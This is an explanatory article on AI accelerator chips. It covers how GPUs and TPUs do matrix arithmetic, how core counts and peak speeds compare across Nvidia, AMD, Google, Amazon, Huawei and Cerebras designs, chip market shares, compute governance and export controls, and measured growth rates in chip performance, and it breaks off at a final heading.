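# AI accelerator hardware: chip generations, software stacks and the governance of computing power

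## What an AI accelerator does, and why governments take an interest

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs many simple calculations in parallel. Chip companies first made GPUs to draw 3D graphics. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the start of the deep-learning era to around 2010–2012, when researchers began training neural networks on GPUs. Several companies have since designed chips specifically for neural networks.

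Developers of the most capable current models (frontier models) use these chips by the thousand. The chips are expensive, a handful of companies design nearly all of them, and the United States restricts who may buy the best ones. Engineering details, such as how many operations a chip does per second or which software runs on it, therefore affect who can build advanced AI.

### The arithmetic

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights (numbers set during training), adds up the products and passes a new list to the next layer. Doing this for many inputs at once is a matrix multiplication. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* describes it in the usual way, with the weights in one matrix and the incoming values in the other. Networks also use other operations, but Simon Boehm's programming worklog *How to Optimize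 a CUDA Matmul Kernel for cuBLAS-like Performance* attributes almost all of the arithmetic in training and running large models to matrix multiplication.

Take two artificial neurons with two weights each, and two inputs of two numbers each. Each row of the left-hand matrix holds one neuron's weights, and each column of the right-hand matrix holds one input:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\cdot5+2\cdot7&1\cdot6+2\cdot8\\3\cdot5+4\cdot7&3\cdot6+4\cdot8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

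The 19 in the top left is the first neuron's response to the first input. In general, multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M × N × K multiply-and-adds, which here makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each one counts as two operations, so the whole product costs 16. (On paper you would do eight multiplications and only four additions. The hardware starts each sum at zero and adds both products to it, hence 16.)

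Each of the four entries can be calculated without knowing the others, so four people could work on them at the same time and finish in two steps instead of eight. Order matters only within an entry, because the sum depends on both products. The entries are also independent in matrices of realistic size. The product of two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices has about 67 million entries, and a machine with enough arithmetic units could work on all of them at once.

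An ordinary processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this. According to Nvidia's introduction to GPU programming, a CPU executes a few tens of threads (sequences of instructions) in parallel, each as fast as possible. A GPU runs each thread more slowly but executes thousands at once, so it gets much more work done overall. It therefore uses more of its transistors for arithmetic than a CPU does, and fewer for caches and for controlling the flow of instructions.

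This trade-off helps only when the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, thousands of slow threads don't help, and a CPU is faster. A language model writing a reply is a mixed case. The model produces text one fragment at a time, because each fragment depends on the ones before it. But in a large model, producing a single fragment takes billions of multiply-and-adds, and most of those can run side by side.

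### Speed, number formats and memory

One arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of them that a chip does per second is its speed in FLOP/s. (Manufacturers tend to write "FLOPS" for both, and the reader has to work out from context whether they mean an amount of work or a rate.)

The peak speed of a chip comes from simple multiplication. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* takes the A100, a GPU from 2020, as its example. The A100 has 108 repeated blocks of arithmetic units and runs at 1.41 billion clock cycles per second. With 16-bit numbers each block completes 1,024 multiply-and-adds per cycle, so:

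$$108 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 \times 1.41\times10^{9} \approx 312\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

That is 312 trillion operations per second, or 312 teraFLOP/s. At this rate, the 8,192-by-8,192 product above, which requires about 1.1 trillion FLOP, would take 3.5 milliseconds. Real programs take longer because they don't keep every unit busy in every cycle, as this rate requires.

The phrase "with 16-bit numbers" refers to a number format, the way a chip stores a number. Each format's name gives the number of bits it uses, from 32 in FP32 and 16 in FP16 down to 4 in FP4. Fewer bits mean less precision. FP32 stores π as 3.1415927, FP16 stores it as 3.140625, and FP4 can represent at most 16 different values. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that FP16 arithmetic is faster than FP32, needs less chip area and takes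 up half the memory. Neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators, notes that developers have been moving to shorter formats over time.

This makes it easy to compare chips unfairly. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives Amazon's Trainium3 chip a speed of 2.52 petaFLOP/s, or 2,520 trillion operations per second, for 8-bit numbers. That is about eight times the A100's figure for 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak speed, so the format accounts for about a factor of two, and the like-for-like gain is nearer to four.

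Most large accelerators store the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth, or data transfer rate, of 4.9 terabytes per second. Nvidia began putting HBM in its data-centre GPUs in 2016, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, while its desktop cards still use a cheaper and slower kind of memory.

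The largest models need more memory than the 144 gigabytes on a Trainium3 chip. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes seven of these chips just to hold it. At 16 bits it takes fourteen. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results constantly over an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips (Nvidia's is called NVLink). Interconnects let companies build machines far larger than any single chip. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes a Google system that joins 9,600 accelerators with two petabytes of shared HBM.

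### Training, inference and software

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets the network's weights, adjusting them little by little as huge amounts of data run through it. Inference uses the finished model, for example to answer a question. One training run takes vastly more computing than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference already took up most of the world's AI computing, and cited an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

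Training and inference place different demands on a chip. In Google's latest generation, the TPU 8t is designed for training and has more arithmetic throughput, while the TPU 8i is designed for inference and has more memory bandwidth. Vahdat writes that each chip can also do the other's job, but less efficiently.

A software stack connects a model's code to the chip. Developers write the model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which passes each operation to a library of kernels, small programs that each run one operation on an accelerator. Nvidia's library for matrix multiplication, cuBLAS, holds several kernels for the same job and selects the one likely to be fastest for matrices of a given size. Below the libraries, a compiler translates code into the chip's own instructions, a runtime launches kernels and manages memory, and a driver passes commands from the operating system to the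 hardware. Each chipmaker has its own lower layers, the best known being Nvidia's proprietary CUDA and AMD's open-source ROCm, so a program tuned for one chip may need work before it runs well on another.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia and AMD design GPUs and sell them to other companies. Google and Amazon design custom chips for neural networks, called the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Trainium respectively. They install these chips in their own data centres and rent them out, although Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative.

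Analysts add up such different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The last column below is from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses this unit.

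| Maker | Accelerators | Newest chips as of December 2026 | Shipped in the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | Rubin | 2,960,000 |
| Google | TPU | TPU 8t and 8i | 976,000 |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | MI455X | 226,000 |
| Amazon | Trainium | Trainium3; Trainium3SR announced, Trainium4 previewed | 221,000 |
| Huawei | Ascend | Ascend 950; two 960 models due in 2027 | 132,000 |

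Nvidia accounts for about 65% of that total. The smaller figures are uncertain. For most of Epoch AI's chip sales figures, the high estimate is about twice the low one. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon, so AMD's narrow lead over Amazon's Trainium is too uncertain to be meaningful. The measure also uses peak speeds from specification sheets and ignores how well the chips perform in practice.

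The line-up changes quickly. *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) describes Nvidia's Rubin as the workhorse of its new platform and lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as customers for AMD's MI455X. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) includes the two latest Trainium announcements, both from this month. In China, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of its older Ascend 910C by September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A supernode is a large group of accelerators linked to work as one machine. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Smaller contenders include Microsoft, with its Maia 200, and Cerebras, which makes chips that are each the size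 of a silicon wafer.

Many developers don't disclose which chips they used to train their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models includes the training hardware for only 38% of the closed models. Nvidia is central among those with known hardware, but a few developers have used chips from more than one supplier. Amazon trained its Nova Pro model on both Trainium and Nvidia chips, and Baidu used both Ascend and Nvidia chips for ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

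### Why governments take an interest

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. A government practises it by requiring developers to report large training runs, paying for computers that universities can use, or banning the sale of advanced chips to a rival country.

The United States banned sales of the most relevant AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Britain, the EU and the United States have all funded public computing for AI. In October 2023 a US executive order required companies to report any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects, which officials can count and withhold far more easily than data or algorithms.

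A single Trainium3 running at its peak 8-bit speed would need more than 1,200 years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand of them would need about 46 days, and longer in practice, since no training run keeps every chip at its peak. Anyone who wants to train a model on that scale therefore has to get a great many chips from a small number of makers.

Control over chips gives governments leverage over AI only while large amounts of computing power stay scarce, and the hardware keeps improving. The central question is whether faster, cheaper and more interchangeable hardware will spread frontier AI or concentrate it, and it could plausibly do either. Hardware is interchangeable when a model developed on one maker's chips runs on another's without much extra work. When computing gets cheaper, a university or a mid-sized company can afford last year's frontier model, but the richest companies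 also pay the lower prices and can spend the savings on a bigger model. Interchangeable chips would make customers less dependent on Nvidia, which would also reduce the harm to a country that lost access to Nvidia's chips.

Ownership figures give only a partial picture of how concentrated AI computing power is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it is growing about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the share held by five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but at Emberson's rate the total grew about eightfold over the same period, so they still ended up with roughly six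 times as much computing power as before. The five companies also rent out much of what they own, so the owner of a chip is often not the one training a model on it.

The sixfold growth matters more if some fixed amount of computing power is enough to build a very useful or very dangerous model, while the shrinking share matters more if a developer needs to keep up with the leaders.

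## What counts as a core, and how core counts have grown

Specification sheets and news stories often express a chip's computing power as a number of cores. Nvidia's H100 has 16,896 CUDA cores and 528 tensor cores, the largest Cerebras chip has 900,000 cores, and Google's TPU v4 has two, though companies run large neural networks on all of them. The counts differ so much mainly because each maker uses "core" for a different-sized piece of the chip.

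### Inside an Nvidia GPU

The A100 has 108 repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has its own arithmetic units, schedulers, local memory and registers (small, very fast storage for the numbers in use). The H100 has 132 SMs, each with 128 CUDA cores and four tensor cores, which gives 132 × 128 = 16,896 CUDA cores. Nvidia also groups the SMs into pairs and the pairs into larger clusters, but this doesn't affect the number of cores.

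A CUDA core is a single arithmetic unit that does one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. The advertised core count normally includes only the units for 32-bit floating-point numbers. In the V100, Nvidia's top chip of 2017, each SM has 64 of those. Nvidia (2017) lists another 64 units per SM for whole numbers and 32 for 64-bit floating-point numbers. If all three kinds counted, the V100 would have 12,800 cores instead of 5,120.

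A CPU core is much bigger than a CUDA core. Unlike a CUDA core, it fetches its own instructions and can run a different program from the core next to it. A scheduler inside the SM takes a group of 32 threads, called a warp, and issues one instruction for the whole group. The CUDA cores then carry out that instruction on 32 different sets of numbers. If 20 threads need the "if" part of an if-else statement and 12 need the "else" part, the two groups can't execute their different instructions in the same cycle, so each group waits while the other works.

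Different SMs can run different instructions at the same time, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain, so the SM is the part of a GPU that most resembles a CPU core. By that standard a V100 has 80 cores. (Each of its SMs has four schedulers, so one could also argue for 320.)

A tensor core multiplies small matrices. The V100's version multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds a third matrix to the result. That is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiply-and-adds, which the tensor core does in one cycle. A CUDA core doing one per cycle would need 64 cycles. The tensor core is much less flexible, since it does only this kind of operation, but neural networks spend most of their computation on it.

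### Twenty years of designs

Nvidia names its chip designs after scientists and mathematicians, and its first data-centre GPUs used the Tesla design of 2006. Earlier GPUs had different units for each stage of drawing a picture, such as placing the corners of shapes and colouring the pixels. Tesla replaced them with one general kind of core, grouped into SMs. Total core counts became meaningful only with this change. (Nvidia also used "Tesla" as a brand for its data-centre cards until 2020, so a "Tesla V100" does not use the Tesla design.) Nvidia added hardware for 64-bit arithmetic in 2008. The Fermi design (2010) made the multiply-and-add more accurate by rounding once at the end instead of after each step.

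Each SM in Kepler (2012) has 192 CUDA cores, compared with 32 in Fermi. The next two designs had smaller SMs, with 128 CUDA cores each in Maxwell (2014) and 64 in Pascal's P100 (2016). The total core count still rose, because the number of SMs grew from 15 in Kepler's K40 to 24 in Maxwell's M40 and 56 in the P100.

The Maxwell-generation M40 is an early example of how misleading a total core count can be. It has slightly more CUDA cores than the K40, but only 96 units for 64-bit numbers, compared with the K40's 960. Physicists often need 64-bit precision, and at that precision the M40 has an eighth of the K40's speed.

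Pascal added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, which earlier chips could only emulate in software. Volta (2017) added the tensor core, and Turing (2018) extended tensor cores to 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers. Turing's data-centre product, the T4, was a small, low-power card rather than a successor to the V100.

Ampere (2020) gave tensor cores more number formats and a shortcut for matrices with many zeros. If at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, the tensor core can skip half the work, which doubles its peak speed. Nvidia often advertises the doubled figure. Most matrices don't fit this pattern unless a developer makes them fit, so the speeds below are for ordinary "dense" matrices unless marked otherwise.

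Hopper (2022) introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and went back to 128 CUDA cores per SM. It also has a separate unit for moving large blocks of data between memories, which leaves the threads free for other work.

Blackwell (2024) combined two pieces of silicon, or dies, in one GPU and added 6-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. Blackwell Ultra (2025) has the same number of transistors as Blackwell, but Nvidia lists its 4-bit speed as 15 petaFLOP/s, up from 10.

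Rubin (2026) has more SMs than Blackwell, and its tensor cores do twice as much per cycle because they add up twice as many terms at once for each entry in a matrix product. In Nvidia's example, a multiplication that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin.

| Design | Year | Product | SMs | CUDA cores | Tensor cores | Transistors (billions) | Dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2006 | C870 | 16 | 128 | – | 0.7 | 1 |
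| Fermi | 2010 | C2050 | 14 | 448 | – | 3.0 | 1 |
| Kepler | 2012 | K40 | 15 | 2,880 | – | 7.1 | 1 |
| Maxwell | 2014 | M40 | 24 | 3,072 | – | 8.0 | 1 |
| Pascal | 2016 | P100 | 56 | 3,584 | – | 15.3 | 1 |
| Volta | 2017 | V100 | 80 | 5,120 | 640 | 21.1 | 1 |
| Turing | 2018 | T4 | 40 | 2,560 | 320 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Ampere | 2020 | A100 | 108 | 6,912 | 432 | 54.2 | 1 |
| Hopper | 2022 | H100 (SXM) | 132 | 16,896 | 528 | 80 | 1 |
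| Blackwell | 2024 | B200 | 148 | 18,944 | 592 | 208 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | full design | 160 | 20,480 | 640 | 208 | 2 |
| Rubin | 2026 | Rubin GPU | 224 | 28,672 (inferred) | 896 | 336 | 2 |

The table gives the year each design first appeared, and some of the products came later. The rows from Kepler to Volta follow Nvidia's comparison of its older cards, and the Ampere and Hopper rows follow Nvidia's white paper on the H100. The Blackwell Ultra total of 20,480 is from TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. The table leaves out Ada Lovelace, a graphics-oriented design from 2022 that Nvidia also sold for data centres.

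Recent chips are harder to document. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's public documents on Blackwell are less thorough than its older ones and concentrate on AI performance. Nvidia's overviews of the original Blackwell omit the number of SMs, although software running on a B200 reports 148. For Rubin, Nvidia gives the number of SMs, tensor cores and transistors, but not CUDA cores. The table's figure of 28,672 CUDA cores assumes that each SM still has 128.

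### From cores to speed

The multiplication that gave the A100's peak speed works for all of these chips:

$$\text{peak FLOP/s} = \text{units} \times \text{operations per unit per cycle} \times \text{clock rate}$$

A CUDA core does one multiply-and-add per cycle, which counts as two operations. The V100 has 5,120 of them and runs at 1.53 billion cycles per second (1.53 GHz):

$$5{,}120 \times 2 \times 1.53\times10^{9} \approx 15.7\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

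Its 640 tensor cores each do 64 multiply-and-adds per cycle, or 128 operations:

$$640 \times 64 \times 2 \times 1.53\times10^{9} \approx 125\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

So an eighth as many units provide eight times the speed.

A CUDA core always performs 2 FLOP per clock cycle on 32-bit numbers, so before Volta, the core count and clock rate were enough to calculate a chip's 32-bit speed. Core count alone was a poor guide even then. Between the K40 and the P100, the number of cores grew by only 24%, while the speed roughly doubled, from 5.0 to 10.6 trillion FLOP/s. Most of the gain came from the clock rate, which rose from 875 to 1,480 million cycles per second.

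The number of operations a tensor core does per cycle changes from one design to the next. At 16 bits, it is 64 multiply-adds in the V100, 256 in the A100 and 512 in the H100. The A100 has 35% more CUDA cores than the V100, but a third fewer tensor cores and a slightly slower clock. Its 16-bit peak is still 312 trillion FLOP/s, two and a half times the V100's, which is a much larger gain than either core count would suggest.

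In the H100, the two kinds of core give these peaks:

$$\text{CUDA cores, 32-bit: } 16{,}896 \times 2 \times 1.98\times10^{9} \approx 67\times10^{12}$$

$$\text{Tensor cores, 16-bit: } 528 \times 512 \times 2 \times 1.83\times10^{9} \approx 989\times10^{12}$$

(The clock rates differ because the H100 has a separate, lower maximum for most tensor-core work. The Nvidia data sheet prints 1,979 trillion for 16-bit numbers, but a footnote marks that as the figure with the shortcut for zeros.)

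The tensor cores are about 15 times as fast as the CUDA cores here, but a factor of two comes from the shorter number format. The H100's CUDA cores can also do 16-bit arithmetic, at about 134 trillion FLOP/s, and the tensor cores are roughly seven times as fast as that. Nvidia's claim that the V100 was 12 times as fast as the P100 for training also compares 16-bit tensor cores with 32-bit CUDA cores. Against the P100's 16-bit speed, which Nvidia uses when it compares the two chips for inference, the V100 is six times as fast.

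A sevenfold gap is still large enough to make the CUDA-core count nearly irrelevant to a chip's peak AI speed. Nvidia (2022) breaks the H100's sixfold gain over the A100 into four parts:

- 22% more SMs
- twice the tensor-core work per SM in each cycle
- another doubling from using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers
- a clock about 1.3 times as fast

The H100 also has 2.4 times as many CUDA cores as the A100. The breakdown omits this increase because the sixfold figure covers only matrix multiplication on tensor cores.

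Tensor-core speed has kept growing faster than CUDA-core speed. From Hopper to Blackwell, the 8-bit tensor-core peak rose from 2 to 5 petaFLOP/s, while the 32-bit speed of the CUDA cores rose from 67 to 80 trillion FLOP/s. From Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia's figures for dense 4-bit arithmetic rise from 10 to 35 petaFLOP/s, and those for the CUDA cores from 80 to 130 trillion FLOP/s. (Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin, but this is for inference and relies on hardware that compresses data on the fly.) The CUDA-core count inferred for Rubin, 28,672, is plausible because the chip would need a clock of about 2.3 GHz to reach 130 trillion FLOP/s, which is a realistic speed.

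CUDA cores still do much of the other work in a network, but some operations use neither CUDA cores nor tensor cores. Language models calculate huge numbers of exponentials to weight earlier words when predicting the next one, and each SM has special function units for these calculations. Between Hopper and Blackwell, the peak rate for exponentials rose by only about a tenth, from 4.5 to 5 trillion per second, so a step that used to be minor could delay the much faster tensor cores. Nvidia roughly doubled the rate in Blackwell Ultra, which speeds up real models without changing either core count.

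### Spare cores and double dies

Nvidia sells the H100 with some of its cores switched off. The chip's die, the GH100, has 144 SMs and 18,432 CUDA cores. The SXM board for large servers has 132 SMs enabled (16,896 cores), and the standard plug-in card has 114 (14,592 cores).

It does this because manufacturing flaws ruin small spots on a die at random, and a large die has more room for them. If each of the 144 SMs had a 2% chance of being faulty (an invented figure), independently of the others, only about 5% of dies (0.98<sup>144</sup>) would have all 144 working, but more than 99.9% would have at least 132. Real flaws also hit parts of the die that have no spares. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, says dies that can't run 132 SMs reliably can still become plug-in cards.

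The share of a die's cores that Nvidia disables in the finished product varies. The K40 uses all 2,880 CUDA cores that AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* lists for its die, and the V100 uses 5,120 of 5,376. The A100 loses a larger share, using 432 of the 512 tensor cores that The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* lists for its full die. Comparisons between the full die of one generation and the finished product of another can therefore be off by 10 or 20% because of disabled cores alone.

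The size of a die also has a hard limit, called the reticle limit. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a mask, and the standard equipment can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia came close to this limit in 2017 with the V100, whose die measured 815 square millimetres, up from 610 for the P100. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Details Volta GV100 GPU, Tesla V100 Accelerator*, Nvidia said it could not build a larger GPU with the manufacturing process of the time. The A100's die is 826 square millimetres and the H100's is 814. In the five years between the V100 and the H100, the number of transistors nearly quadrupled while the die area barely changed, because manufacturers made the transistors smaller.

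With Blackwell, Nvidia doubled the silicon area by putting two dies of nearly the maximum size in one package. Blackwell has 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper, but each die has only 1.3 times as many, so most of the increase came from adding the second die. Rubin also has two dies, and it has about 60% more transistors than Blackwell because each die holds more.

In practice, two dies count as one GPU if an ordinary program can use all their cores and memory without the programmer splitting it up. By this test, Nvidia's K80, from 2014, was two GPUs. Nvidia advertised it with 4,992 CUDA cores, but the link between its two dies was slow, and the board appeared to programs as two GPUs with 2,496 cores each. Programmers who wanted to use all the cores had to divide the work between them. Blackwell also has two dies, but it counts as one GPU because software can treat it as one. Its dies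 share a cache and exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, which is more than the 8 terabytes per second that the chip gets from its HBM.

In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack of Rubin chips as the NVL144, counting each die as a GPU. It now sells the same rack as the NVL72, counting each two-die package as one GPU. Anyone adding up GPUs from announcements therefore has to check whether the figures are for dies or packages.

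### Other makers' cores

AMD's chips have a similar layout to Nvidia's under other names. Del Sozzo and colleagues match AMD's compute units to SMs, its stream processors to CUDA cores and its matrix cores to tensor cores. Counts of these units don't predict relative speed, even though the units correspond fairly well. AMD's MI355X, from 2025, has 256 compute units and 16,384 stream processors. That is 60% more compute units than Blackwell Ultra has SMs, but 20% fewer stream processors than it has CUDA cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the MI355X's peak 16-bit speed is 12% higher than that of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra product. At 64 bits it is 63 times as fast, because Nvidia has cut back its 64-bit hardware and AMD has kept it. AMD's MI300X, from 2023, has more compute units than the MI355X, at 304, but only about half its 16-bit speed.

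Intel's counterpart to the SM is the Xe core, which contains vector engines. Each vector engine is 512 bits wide and can work on sixteen 32-bit numbers at once, so it corresponds to a group of 16 CUDA cores. Comparing Intel's vector engine count directly with Nvidia's CUDA core count would understate Intel's chips by a factor of 16.

Google's TPU departs further from the GPU. The first version, which Google began using in 2015, has a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. The weights stay in place in the grid while the inputs move across it, and each cell multiplies an input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum and hands the sum to the next cell. The formula for peak speed works here as well:

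$$65{,}536 \times 2 \times 0.7\times10^{9} \approx 92\times10^{12}\ \text{8-bit operations per second}$$

One could count this chip's 65,536 cells as separate cores or the whole chip as one core. Each cell does one multiply-and-add per cycle, just like a CUDA core. But the cells can't run a program or do anything except take part in a matrix multiplication, so the count of one is at least as reasonable.

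Google uses "TensorCore" for a much larger unit than what Nvidia calls a tensor core. The TPU v4 has two TensorCores, each with four grids of 128 by 128 multipliers and some supporting units. Nvidia's A100 has 432 tensor cores, 216 times as many, but the two chips have similar peak 16-bit speeds, at 275 trillion FLOP/s for the TPU v4 and 312 trillion for the A100. They also perform similar numbers of multiply-and-adds per cycle, with 131,072 for the TPU v4 and 110,592 for the A100.

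Each of the 900,000 cores in Cerebras's WSE-3 has its own small memory and runs its own instructions. In this respect it is more like an SM, or even a small CPU core, than a CUDA core, though it does far less arithmetic than an SM. Cerebras gets around the reticle limit by printing the same pattern many times on one wafer and wiring the copies together, and it builds in spare cores so that data can bypass faulty ones. The chip measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100. It has about 53 times as many cores as the H100 has CUDA cores, so its core count is high mainly because the chip is so large, not because the cores are more densely packed than Nvidia's.

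### When the count is useful

Core counts are most useful for comparing two products with the same design, but even then they omit much of what determines speed. The SXM version of the H100 has 16% more cores of each kind than the plug-in card, but its peak speed is about 31% higher, according to Nvidia's data sheet (67 versus 51 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, with the same ratio at 16 bits). The extra cores account for roughly half of the difference. The rest comes from a faster clock, which the SXM board can sustain because its power limit is 700 watts, compared with 350 for the card.

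Comparing chips across generations or makers requires all three factors in the formula, plus the number format. For AI work, the figure to compare is the peak speed of the matrix units on dense matrices, at the same number of bits for each chip. US export rules start from a measure of this kind and don't use core counts.

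## How fast the chips have improved, and by what means

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that AI computing had increased 1,000-fold in eight years. Rahman (2024), writing for Epoch AI in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, put the growth at 36% a year, or about 12-fold in eight years. Both figures measure the peak speed of AI chips. They differ partly because Huang compared 16-bit arithmetic on an old chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a new one, while Rahman used 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of chips.

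### Moore's law and Huang's law

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not its speed. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1975 that this number would double about every two years. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have come close. The C870 of 2007 had 0.7 billion transistors and the B300 of 2025 has 208 billion, or 297 times as many, which means a doubling every 2.2 years. (The B300 has two dies. Counting only one of them, the doubling time is 2.5 years.)

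For decades, chips with more transistors were also faster, because smaller transistors used proportionally less power and could switch faster without overheating the chip. This relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, and designers have since had to make chips faster in other ways.

"Huang's law" is a looser term for the speed-up of AI chips. The magazine *IEEE Spectrum* coined it, according to Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post. It has never had a fixed rate. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes the Wall Street Journal's version from 2020, in which performance more than doubles every two years. Merritt's post has a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, and Huang's 2024 speech at the Computex trade fair had the same gain in eight. The speech, as IoT World Today reported it, compared 19 trillion FLOP/s on a Pascal chip from 2016 with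 20,000 trillion on Blackwell:

$$\frac{20{,}000}{19}\approx 1{,}053, \qquad 1{,}053^{1/8}\approx 2.39$$

Speed therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the growth as 138% a year, a doubling every 0.8 years, but object that this figure rests on only five chips or designs and mixes number formats. The 19 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the 20,000 trillion figure is for 4-bit numbers and also assumes the shortcut for matrices with many zeros.

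Halving the number length twice, from 16 bits to 4, accounts for a factor of four, and the shortcut for another two. Without them, Blackwell's speed is 2,500 trillion FLOP/s and the gain is 132-fold, or 84% a year. The starting point raises that rate, because Pascal was Nvidia's last data-centre design without tensor cores and the comparison therefore captures their whole effect. From the V100 of 2017, which already had them, to Blackwell in 2024, the 16-bit peak rose 20-fold, or about 53% a year.

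Huang's figure reflects a real benefit to a model's owner if the model works as well with 4-bit numbers as it used to with 16-bit ones. But the figure is a poor guide to the future, because a 4-bit format can't be shortened by another 12 bits.

### Growth at a fixed number format

To measure growth without changing the format, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They used Nvidia's documents where possible and online databases otherwise. For each chip they took the theoretical peak speed, from tensor cores if the chip had them for the format in question and from CUDA cores if not. They treated a GPU with two dies as one chip. Then they fitted an exponential curve:

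$$\hat{Y}=\alpha e^{\beta t}$$

Here *t* is the year and *Ŷ* is the estimated speed. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln *Ŷ* = ln α + β*t*, so ordinary linear regression can estimate β. The annual growth rate is then e<sup>β</sup> − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / β. For 16-bit arithmetic, β is about 0.484, so speed grows 62% a year and doubles every 1.43 years.

For 32-bit arithmetic, growth is 51% a year, which means doubling every 1.67 years. The shortcut for zeros adds about ten percentage points to both rates.

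64-bit speed grew more slowly. It rose 40% a year among chips with more than eight 64-bit units per SM, doubling every 2.05 years, and 20% a year among chips with eight or fewer, doubling every 3.79 years. The 64-bit peak of Nvidia's top chips has fallen since the H100 of 2022, as Nvidia has cut back hardware that neural networks don't need.

The 102 chips include many minor variants. Ampere alone contributes 16 models, among them low-power cards and a version with slower links made for China, and each counts as much as the A100. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the fastest GPU of each year, which left 18. Growth at 16 bits was slightly higher, at 69% a year, so the minor variants had not inflated the original estimate. That is close to the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked.

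Even these series don't hold the format entirely fixed. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use their 32-bit speeds for those years. This is reasonable, because those chips ran 16-bit work at 32-bit speed, but the trend therefore includes one halving of the bits. Their slowest chip does 0.35 trillion FLOP/s and their fastest does 2,250 trillion (Nvidia lists slightly different Blackwell speeds for different servers), which is growth of 63% a year over 18 years. Removing the factor of two from the halving lowers that only to 57%.

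The 32-bit series has a bigger problem because from 2020 it uses tensor-core speeds in a format called TF32, which accepts 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. The CUDA cores still do full 32-bit arithmetic, and their peak speed rose from 0.35 trillion FLOP/s in 2007 to 80 trillion in Blackwell, or about 38% a year, well below the study's 51%.

### Why Epoch AI's rate is lower

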